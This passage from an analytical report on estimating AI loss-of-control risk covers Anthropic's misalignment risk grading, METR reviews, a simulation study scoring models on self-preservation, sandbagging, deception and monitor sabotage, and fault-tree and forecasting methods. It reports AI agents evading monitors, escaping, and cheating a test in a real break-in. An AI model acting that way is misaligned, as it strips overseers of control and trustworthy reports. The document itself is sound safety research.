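| Kind of misalignment | Exists | Harm if it exists | Missed by safeguards | Product |
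|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed (100%) | Low (0.1%) | Harm likely to be mitigated (20%) | 0.02% |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (1%) | No grade (30%) | Harm somewhat likely to be mitigated (40%) | 0.12% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate grade (20%) | No separate grade (0.5%) | Harm likely to be mitigated (20%) | 0.02% |

The total is 0.16% a year, and three quarters of it comes from pervasive misalignment, which nobody has observed. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead of 1%, the total is 0.64%. If it means 0.1%, the total is about 0.05%. Both readings fit the words, but their totals differ about twelvefold. None of the eight claims in the August report covers how much harm pervasive misalignment would do, so no grade supports the 30%.

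Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four weaker judgements. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its attempts to train misaligned ones, somewhat unlikely given the training process, and unlikely given the alignment assessment. The combined probability depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose the starting probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and three independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds. The result is 1 to 32, or 3%. If all three depend on one assumption and together halve the odds only once, the result is 1 to 8, or 11%.

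The four judgements all assume that models lack strong covert capabilities. If models had them, past good behaviour, clean assessments and a lack of monitoring alerts would all be weaker evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models have such capabilities, and that if they do, the probability of pervasive misalignment is 10% and safeguards miss 95% of the harm. The pervasive term then becomes 2.85%, and the average risk across both cases rises from 0.16% to about 0.43%. Grading each claim separately does not show this shared dependence, which is the hidden factor from the four-link example.

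Anthropic's argument that safeguards would limit the harm has a similar weak point. Anthropic expects that a model attempting serious sabotage would have to try many times, that many of these attempts would be monitored, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of detection, ten attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one detection. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model with one reliable way past the monitor could use it every time. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would look clearly different from the minor kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

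Mowshowitz regards the formula as an accounting identity, true but of little use unless someone can measure its terms. Even without measurements, it shows which terms have no estimate and how much each one matters. It also reveals a problem with adding grades. Anthropic rates the risk through the eight pathways as "very low" but the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total can't be lower than its largest part, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" whatever the incidents showed.

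The estimate of risk through other pathways is the least supported part. Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that eliminating eight listed dangers is reassuring about unlisted ones only if nobody had prepared for the eight in particular. Anthropic had spent months preparing for them. The break-in at Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat on a test and did not require a model that intended sabotage.

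### What other developers publish

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

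These policies handle misalignment less well than misuse. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies concentrate on predefined dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, have almost no process for finding unknown ones, and describe open research questions instead of measures against loss of control. A company that leaves misalignment out of its risk modelling has nowhere to include P(A | C) in its assessment, however many tests of model behaviour it publishes.

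OpenAI's system cards include outside evaluations of deception, and METR judged the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low mainly because of what the model could not do. Google DeepMind's published tests of stealth and situational awareness also support an argument from inability, and reaching an alert threshold triggers further action. These arguments are shorter than Anthropic's and easier to check, but they no longer hold once models pass the tests.

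METR has also assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. The agents scored about 72% on a test of subverting oversight, compared with about 90% for human experts. The assessment excluded indirect ways in which AI could undermine human control, so it covers less than Anthropic's eight pathways.

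The terms of access can limit what outside reviewers find and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review based only on a company's own report can find gaps in the argument but can't discover an incident that the company missed.

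### Words in place of numbers

Stating the verdict in words avoids implying a precision that nobody has. If Anthropic had published 0.16%, readers might have treated it as a measurement, although most of it would come from the 1% guess about unknown misalignment. Words also leave room for the argument. Because Anthropic wrote out its reasons, METR could grade each claim, and it would have had much less to examine in a single percentage without the reasoning.

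A report can also state the conditions under which its verdict would change. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models are unreliable at complex work and people review all of it closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out major technical work with very little oversight. A company could track its position between these two cases by measuring how much code and research its staff accept without reading.

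But a verbal rating can stay the same while the risk changes. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than any earlier model but still called the risk "very low". If "very low" covers everything from 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have risen many times over before the rating changed. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, when its uncertainty grew, so readers can't tell whether the company thinks catastrophe has become more likely or only that its estimate has become less reliable. A numerical range would show the difference. If only the uncertainty grew, a range of 0.1% to 0.3% could widen to 0.05% to 0.35% while its midpoint stayed at 0.2%.

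Anthropic and METR can also agree that a risk is "very low" while meaning different things. Anthropic might mean one in ten thousand and METR one in two hundred, and they would still appear to agree in the review. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research more precisely, as a doubling of the pace of progress, so METR could disagree about whether the July models had crossed it, even while both called the catastrophic risk low.

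## Checking an estimate against simulated failures and direct forecasts

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but a company that rates its loss-of-control risk "very low" has no such record, because the event has never happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet people build these models so that they don't have to wait for the outcomes.

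An assessor can make some checks without outcome data. One is to vary each input over its plausible range and see how much the result changes. In the fault tree for the escaped coding agent, a poor estimate of the gap in the network filter distorts the result far less than a poor estimate of the chance of an attempt. The assessor can also substitute another panel's answers and see whether the same inputs still affect the result most.

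A risk model can pass both tests and still be wrong, because neither compares it with anything outside the model. An assessor can compare its estimate with how often AI systems fail in simulations of loss of control, or with the probability forecasters give for loss of control itself.

### Four hundred simulated cases

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a November 2026 study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, examined whether cheap tests of separate traits predict how often a model fails in longer simulations. The researchers scored 13 models on three factors, using 29 tasks:

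- *Misaligned motive* covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- *Harm-enabling capability* covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- *Monitoring evasion* covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitor.

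Each of these 13 traits gets a score from 0 to 1, and a factor's score is the average of its traits. The loss-of-control (LoC) score is the product of the three factors:

LoC = M × C × E

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion scores about 0.10, the product of the three. The researchers multiply the factors because they think loss of control requires all three. For example, a capable model with bad motives is still controllable if it can't evade the monitor. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

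The researchers then built 20 simulated scenarios in four groups of five. Each scenario has 20 cases that differ only in surface details. In *autonomous misevolution*, an agent extends its own abilities or access beyond what its operators allowed. In *malicious competition*, it harms another program that shares its computer or data source. In *covert scheming*, it appears to do its job while secretly doing something else. In *cooperative subversion*, several agents get around a restriction that one agent could not easily bypass alone.

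A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful act and a monitor misses it. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the act had taken place, with access to the agent's log and the simulated computer.

For each scenario, the researchers calculated an LoC score from the three traits it combined, such as self-preservation, autonomy and deception. They then compared the scores with failure rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

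| What each point represents | Number of points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, averaged over all scenarios | 13 | 0.84 |
| One model in one scenario, all groups | 260 | 0.57 |
| Autonomous misevolution only | 65 | 0.51 |
| Malicious competition only | 65 | 0.55 |
| Covert scheming only | 65 | 0.62 |
| Cooperative subversion only | 65 | 0.64 |

### What the correlations support

The scores are useful for ranking models. If scores and failure rates follow a joint normal distribution, the model with the higher score also has the higher failure rate in about 82% of pairs when the correlation is 0.84, and in about 69% when it is 0.57, compared with 50% by chance.

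With only 13 models, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which probably share much of their training. Counting them as one model widens the interval to about 0.40 to 0.97. At 0.40, the higher-scoring model would be the worse one in only 63% of pairs.

A correlation also doesn't measure the level of risk. If every failure rate in the study were a thousand times lower, the correlation would still be 0.84. The LoC score is not a probability either. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases, nearly twice the highest LoC score of any model. Some of the score's components would make little sense in a probability. For example, the curiosity score includes how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous.

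Some of the simulated failures are partly obedience to the prompt. In one covert-scheming scenario, the system prompt tells the agent to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program that it is supposed to destroy. In a misevolution scenario, the prompt gives the agent a grandiose role in charge of the future of intelligence. An agent that fails in these scenarios has followed a bad instruction or played a role, and it may never do anything similar unprompted. AM-Bench gives better evidence about unprompted attempts because its instructions mentioned neither the threat nor the opportunity, while the Tsinghua scenarios are better evidence of what happens when somebody gives an agent bad instructions.

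The predictor and the outcome also overlap, because the evasion tests and the 400 cases both measure whether a model can hide a risky act from a monitor. Part of the correlation is therefore between two versions of the same test. None of the 20 scenarios uses situational awareness as the means of evasion, so they don't test whether it leads to failures. It still raises the models' evasion scores, because they averaged 0.71 on it, compared with 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strong on awareness but much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against the monitor.

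GPT-4.1 was both monitor and judge, which could bias the failure rates in either direction. A stronger monitor would have caught more harmful acts, lowering the rates. But if GPT-4.1 as judge overlooked a harmful act, the researchers counted the case as safe, which would make the rates too low.

Changing the factors gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B on examples that targeted its three worst motives (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on general ability tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Retraining on all five motives also brought the failure rate to 25% but lowered the ability average by nearly three points. This suggests that motive influences failure, at least in this model.

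Changing the monitor had a smaller effect. When the researchers told it to watch for deception and persuasion, the model's strongest methods of evasion, the overall failure rate fell only from 32% to 30%. The rate fell from 48% to 37% in malicious competition and from 22% to 17% in cooperative subversion, so the average for the other two groups must have risen, from about 29% to 33%. The warning may have drawn the monitor's attention away from other methods. With both changes, the failure rate was 22%.

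The researchers acknowledge three limitations. Multiplying the factors leaves out how motive, capability and evasion interact during a long task. The failures are contained simulations, and more realistic ones are still needed. The tests will also need updating as agents gain tools and work together more. The models tested are already some way behind the best of late 2026, as the newest from OpenAI and Google were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

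One real incident suggests that the simulated behaviours are plausible. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that agents with a seemingly benign task can set dangerous sub-goals, organise into hierarchies and try to cover their tracks.

### From a simulated failure rate to a check

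A simulated failure combines the capability, attempt and failed-safeguard links of the four-link chain. It leaves out recovery and assumes that the agent encounters the situation. Suppose a company's agents fail in 32% of simulated situations and would fail at the same rate in similar real ones. The simulation doesn't supply the other figures, so suppose also that the agents do 10,000 runs a year, one run in 100,000 presents such a situation, and staff fail to recover control one time in five. The risk is then about 0.6% a year. If one run in 1,000 presents such a situation, the risk is about 47%.

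Simulations are more useful for testing the assessor's method. Before testers run a new model through the scenarios, the assessor could predict its failure rate using the same tests, experts and way of combining probabilities as in the risk estimate. If the method predicts 5% and the model fails in 32% of cases, the method has a flaw that the assessor can look for. A good prediction would show that the method works on the closest events that anyone can count, but would not prove that it works for real loss of control.

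### Asking for the probability of the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

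In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of similar forecasts made by language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the dashboard. The table gives the medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
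| Language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute reports that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030.

These answers allow a simple consistency check. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities and medians combined like averages, the experts' 0.3% for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, their 2% for 2050 would imply 25%, and their 5% for 2100 would imply 38%. These chances should be equal, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 doesn't depend on the end date in the question. The mismatch is modest for rounded medians, and the answers for 2030 and 2050 fit together well.

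A catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity, the event being forecast, is different from loss of control. Terrorists could use an obedient AI system to kill that many people without anyone losing control of it, and an escaped copy of a coding agent could survive for years on rented servers without killing anyone. A direct forecast is therefore useful as a check only after the assessor has thought about how the two events relate.

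The bowtie study, for example, put the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2070. Both numbers can be right if about one loss of control in four leads to such a catastrophe and none happens any other way. If misuse or war accounts for half of the forecast catastrophes, the share of losses of control that lead to one falls to about one in eight. Someone who thinks most losses of control would kill that many people has to reject one of the numbers.

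The definition of harm can change a forecast more than any disagreement about AI. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is 31 times the 2% for a catastrophe. The large Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used a threshold between these two, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to the University of Queensland (2026), its experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to cause harm on that scale if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years.

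A median also doesn't show how much individual forecasters disagree. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An estimate can therefore match a panel's median and still be far from many of its members' forecasts.

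### When language models make the forecast

The dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses the four highest-scoring models on a general capability index, with one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each week, every model does its own web research and submits a probability with reasons and sources, and the dashboard reports the median.

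For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The two models in between must therefore each have given at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was far below the other models' and close to the human experts'.

The forecasts also imply that the danger grows with time. The models' forecast for the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the average after the first twelve months has to be about 0.14% a year, fourteen times as high. A company checking its estimate for next year should use the twelve-month figure, since dividing the 2050 forecast by the number of years would greatly overstate the models' forecast for the near term.

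In AIRO, the models also predicted the best score on the index six months ahead. When each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This method links a capability score directly to a risk estimate, but the link comes entirely from the models' judgement.

Language models are now close to skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

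In July, several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the Metaculus result is better evidence because people and bots competed in the same season. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close.

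Skill on these questions may not carry over to loss of control, a catastrophe that has never happened and for which data are extremely sparse. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think AI forecasts well where data are plentiful, such as in weather and finance, and worse where data are sparse.

Very small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.3%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that result is 13% if the first forecaster is right and 74% if the second is. This favours the lower figure, but the higher one remains plausible even after 100 questions. Forecasters rarely face that many comparable questions about rare disasters, so a good general record is weak evidence about whether their 0.3% should have been 2%.

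Agreement between AIRO and the human panel is weak confirmation too, because the models search the web, where they can find the panel's results and many other published estimates. They are also forecasting the behaviour of systems like themselves, which is the circularity that Jackson and colleagues warn about.

### Narrow steps or the whole outcome

If forecasters can give a probability for the whole outcome, estimating each step may be unnecessary. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI in a public discussion of SaferAI's cyber risk models, for which experts had judged one stage of an attack at a time. Roger suggested showing experts the AI model and everything it can do, then asking them for the median annual damage.

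Roger argues that a chain of fixed steps leaves out factors that could massively change the total. The number of attacks might soar if attacks became very profitable, and defenders might improve their security once they were losing a lot of money. Governments or AI companies might intervene drastically if the damage were visibly mounting. Defenders could also use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own software. An expert who thinks about the total can take all of these into account, including any that the chain's designer left out.

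In the LEAP survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. A chain that runs from capability to failed recovery at one company would not include this possibility.

Roger also thinks that the risk model contributes much more to an estimate in nuclear safety, and that people learn much less from multiplying the number of attackers by the attacks, successes and damage. Roger does not consider benchmark scores very informative about what an AI model such as Claude Mythos Preview would do in the world. But Roger supports asking experts for their reasons, and even for small models of their own, because other people can then check them.

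Kryś argues that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Even for narrow steps, SaferAI's experts often interpreted the same question differently. If someone asks them for the total risk, each may imagine a different scenario without saying so, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or just have different scenarios in mind. Kryś cites a standard elicitation textbook, which refers to older studies where splitting up a question gave better answers, but accepts that those findings may not carry over.

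The chain also shows where the risk comes from. An estimate for each stage helps a company choose between a better network filter and more staff training, while a total of $50 million a year does not.

Kryś added that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions, but Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Putting their agreed steps into a model that the organisers chose hides this disagreement, and most of the experts might reject the model. Kryś replied that experts may disagree about the total because they read the question differently, a problem the narrow approach removes. But Kryś conceded that averaging over many experts' own readings might be an advantage, just as the average of a crowd's guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

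Roger's objection about missing considerations has more force for loss of control than for cybercrime, because the steps are largely imagined. But the total is also hard to judge, because experts have no past totals to start from. Neither side had tested which approach is more accurate. Kryś wanted to use both and calibrate the narrow estimates against the broad ones, but lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

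Simulated failures are an easy way to run the comparison. Before a new model goes through a set of scenarios, half of a panel could estimate how often it will attempt the harmful act and how often it will then evade the monitor. The other half could estimate the failure rate directly. The results would show which half came closer, at least for events of that kind.

### When the two estimates disagree

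Suppose the fault tree for the escaped coding agent gives 0.03%, and a panel that considers the whole outcome gives 1%. The assessor should first check that both numbers refer to the same event. They may not conflict if the panel also counted copies that escape from customers' computers or copies that the company removes within thirty days.

The next step is to find out which part of the chain the panel would change. The fault tree multiplies a 1% chance of an attempt by a 14.5% chance that the copy gets out and a 20% chance that the company fails to remove it. If the panel accepts the 1% chance of an attempt, its overall estimate of 1% requires every attempt to succeed and the company never to remove a copy, which hardly anyone would believe. The panel must think either that attempts are much more likely, at about 34% if the other two figures stand, or that copies could escape in ways the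 tree doesn't include. The assessor can ask the panel which it believes.

It helps to ask the same people to estimate both the steps and the total, as Bates did in the survey on existential risk, because a gap between the two then can't come from a difference of opinion between groups. A person whose total doesn't match their steps has either thought of something outside the chain, treated linked steps as independent, or made a mistake. If they point out, for example, that the same neglect can cause both an escape and a failed removal, the assessor has a reason to change the chain.

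The direct forecast may instead be the one that needs revising. An expert might give 1% out of general unease, then work through the steps and find no route to loss of control that supports that figure. The expert can then reasonably lower the forecast, provided they do so freely. If an assessor presses experts to match the step-by-step estimate, their forecasts will agree with it but no longer serve as a check on it.

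If the gap remains after these checks, averaging the two estimates would hide the disagreement. The arithmetic mean of 0.03% and 1% is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is about 0.17%, neither of which is anyone's estimate. Keeping both figures also lets the assessor see where they agree, which Jackson and colleagues consider more useful for many decisions than the exact level of risk. The same safeguard may come first under both estimates even though they differ thirtyfold, and the company can then introduce it without settling which estimate is right. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release does depend on the level of risk, because a company with a limit of 0.1% would meet it by one estimate and exceed it tenfold by the other.

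## How much of the number comes from evidence

A company that limits loss-of-control risk to 0.1% may meet that limit by one estimate and exceed it by another, so it needs to know which parts of each estimate rest on evidence. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. To see how much the other inputs matter, an assessor can give each input a range, multiply the midpoints, and calculate how much each range adds to the uncertainty. The assessor can then replace each assumption with a plausible alternative.

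### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. As before, the event is that within a year a coding agent starts a copy of itself outside the company, and the copy is still running thirty days later. For each of the four links, the assessor is 90% sure that the true value lies within the range in the table.

| Link | 90% range | Midpoint | Result with this link at its lowest | Result with this link at its highest |
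|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.5–0.9 | 0.67 | 4 in a million | 8 in a million |
| Propensity | 0.00001–0.1 | 0.001 | 0.06 in a million | 580 in a million |
| Safeguards fail | 0.05–0.5 | 0.16 | 2 in a million | 18 in a million |
| Control not recovered | 0.01–0.3 | 0.055 | 1 in a million | 32 in a million |

The midpoints are geometric means, because an ordinary midpoint for propensity would be 0.05, which is 5,000 times the lowest value. Multiplying the four midpoints gives

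0.67 × 0.001 × 0.16 × 0.055 ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million.

Varying propensity across its range, with the other links at their midpoints, changes the result from about 6 in 100 million to about 6 in 10,000. Varying capability across its range changes the result by less than a factor of two, so even if better autonomy tests established that capability was exactly 0.67, the estimate would be almost as uncertain as before.

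Assuming the system will certainly try raises the result to about 0.6%, a thousand times the original estimate. Nuclear engineers use a similar calculation. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined measures of how much a plant's safety features matter for reducing the risk further and for keeping it at its present level. To measure how much a feature keeps the risk down, engineers often calculate its *risk achievement worth*, which is the risk if the feature certainly fails divided by the present risk. Setting each link's probability to 1 in turn gives ratios of 1,000 for propensity, 18 for recovery, 6 for safeguards and 1.5 for capability.

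The ranking of the links depends on the measure. Setting any one link to zero removes the whole risk, so a measure based on how far the risk could fall would rank all four equally. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, by advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also cautions that different measures give different insights.

### Dividing the uncertainty

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

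log(result) = log(capability) + log(propensity) + log(safeguards fail) + log(not recovered)

If the links are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up too. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) The width of a range on a base-10 scale is the number of powers of ten it covers, so propensity has a width of 4. If the assessor's uncertainty about each logarithm follows a bell curve, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. That multiple is the same for every link, so each link's share of the total variance is its squared width divided by the sum of the squared widths.

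| Link | Width in powers of ten | Squared width | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Propensity | 4.00 | 16.00 | 83% |
| Safeguards fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Control not recovered | 1.48 | 2.18 | 11% |

The squared widths add up to 19.25, and the square root of that is 4.39 powers of ten. The 90% range for the result therefore runs from about 4 in 100 million to 9 in 10,000, a factor of about 24,000.

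The link that autonomy and research tests inform most directly contributes under 1% of this uncertainty. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how modellers often examine the uncertainties that are easiest to study, which may be the least relevant. Dutch researchers call this "lampposting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. An evaluator who responds to a wide risk estimate by commissioning another autonomy test may be doing the same.

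The median is 6 in a million, but the average is about 3 in 10,000, or 55 times the median, if values above 1 count as 1. As with Bates's synthetic forecasts, the average is the figure to compare with a limit. About three quarters of the average comes from the one-in-twenty chance that propensity is above 0.1, the top of its stated range. The assessor gave no information about how far above 0.1 it might be, so this part of the average comes from the choice of a bell curve.

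These shares also depend on the links being independent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that with independent inputs the shares add up to one and can be read as proportions of the variance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that there is no single way to divide the variance when inputs depend on each other. For example, if assessors who expect a high propensity also tend to expect weak safeguards, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithms, the total variance rises by about a fifth, and that increase can't be assigned to either link alone.

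### Assumptions that add no variance

Suppose a second assessor fixes propensity at 0.00001 because no earlier model in the family has ever tried to escape. Propensity now has no range, so it contributes nothing to the variance. Recovery accounts for 67% of the remaining variance, safeguards for 31% and capability for 2%. The estimate is 60 in a billion, with a range from about 7 to 500 in a billion.

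A third assessor assumes the system will try, and fixes propensity at 1. The variance shares are the same as the second assessor's, but the estimate is 0.6%, with a range from 0.07% to 4.6%. For both assessors, the top of the range is about 63 times the bottom, compared with 24,000 times in the original estimate, so both estimates look much more precise. But the bottom of the third assessor's range is more than a thousand times the top of the second's.

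Variance shares can't show how much an estimate depends on a fixed value, and published risk models contain many fixed values. Murray and colleagues explain that a network like theirs would normally include a "leak" term for routes to harm that nobody has modelled, and that they set it to zero for simplicity. An analysis of the model's spread wouldn't show this choice. Variance shares cover only uncertainty about a model's parameters, which NRC guidance separates from uncertainty about its structure and completeness.

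Saltelli and colleagues describe how the Dutch public health institute, at the government's request, estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, and those with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest support. The assumption at the top of the list, which the ministry had asked the institute to make, was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. If they don't, the right answer is zero, which is outside the published range.

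An input's range can also be too narrow. The safety model for the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models and used a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year for the rate at which water seeps through the rock. Researchers then found chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably moving through cracks. Varying the rate within the original range could not have revealed the error.

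The solution is to replace the assumption itself and recalculate. The table keeps the other three links at their midpoints and uses propensity values from the methods for estimating whether a capable system would try.

| Assumption about propensity | Value over the year | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The system will try | 100% | 1 in 170 |
| After one clean year, all attempt rates were equally likely beforehand | 50% | 1 in 340 |
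| Experts gave a 10% chance of hidden harmful aims, and the model then passed a test | 4% | 1 in 4,300 |
| The guess in the fault tree | 1% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Earlier models never tried, so this one almost certainly won't | 0.001% | 1 in 17 million |

With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the company fails under the first two assumptions and passes under the other three. The first two values are also above the range of 0.00001 to 0.1 in the original example, so choosing that range already meant judging that a clean record and good test results count for a lot.

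An assessor can also work out how much each link lowers the estimate. A probability of 6 in a million is about 5.2 powers of ten below certainty, which is 1. Propensity accounts for 3.0 of these, recovery for 1.3, safeguards for 0.8 and capability for 0.2, so 57% of the reduction comes from propensity. For the second assessor, who fixed propensity at 0.00001, propensity's share of the reduction is 69%, although its share of the variance was zero. For the third assessor, its share of the reduction is zero, because an assumed propensity of 1 does not lower the estimate.

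If an attempt were certain, the evidence on the other three links would support an estimate of about 0.6%. The estimate of 6 in a million is a thousand times lower entirely because of the value chosen for propensity.

### What Shapley analysis divides

SaferAI uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory, to divide a change in risk among the factors that caused it. The analyst switches the factors from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, and records how much the risk rises at each switch. The rise from each factor depends on the order of the switches, so the analyst averages it over all possible orders.

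Suppose a new model raises capability from 0.02 to 0.67 and the chance that safeguards fail from 0.08 to 0.16, while propensity stays at 0.001 and failed recovery at 0.055. The risk rises 67-fold, from about 9 to 590 in 100 million. If capability changes first, it adds 286 and safeguards then add 295. If safeguards change first, they add 9 and capability then adds 572. Averaging the two orders attributes 429 (74%) of the increase to capability and 152 (26%) to safeguards.

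SaferAI does the calculation on logarithms instead, because its risk models multiply their factors. The order then makes no difference, and each factor's share is

share = log(new value / old value) / sum of the sizes of all such logarithms

which gives 84% for capability and 16% for safeguards. Propensity gets nothing because it didn't change. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's researchers explain that using logarithms avoids giving too little credit to factors that an attack cannot do without.

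In the Shapley analysis, capability accounts for 84% of the increase in risk since the previous model. It accounts for only 0.3% of the variance because the uncertainty about the present level of risk comes almost entirely from other factors. A company that watches capability scores because of the Shapley result would be right about what is pushing the risk up, but the scores wouldn't tell it how high the risk is.

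SaferAI applied the method to the increase in cyber risk compared with a world where attackers have no AI. None of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) was consistently the largest across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts' reasons for this included a higher risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

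Some shares were negative, because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder some attackers. SaferAI divides each factor's contribution by the sum of all the contributions, ignoring signs in the sum, so the shares alone don't show how much the total risk changed. If one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are 50% and −50%, although the total risk hasn't changed.

Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so an assessor would have to compare the new model with an earlier one. The earlier model's propensity is as hard to know as the new one's, and if the assessor uses the same guess for both, propensity will always appear to contribute nothing to the difference in risk.

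SaferAI measures uncertainty separately, with an index of how much the distribution of total risk would shift if one factor's value were known. For cybercrime, the four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, and no single factor explained most of it. The uncertainty is spread much less evenly in the loss-of-control example because the range for propensity covers four powers of ten.

### When capability evidence decides the answer

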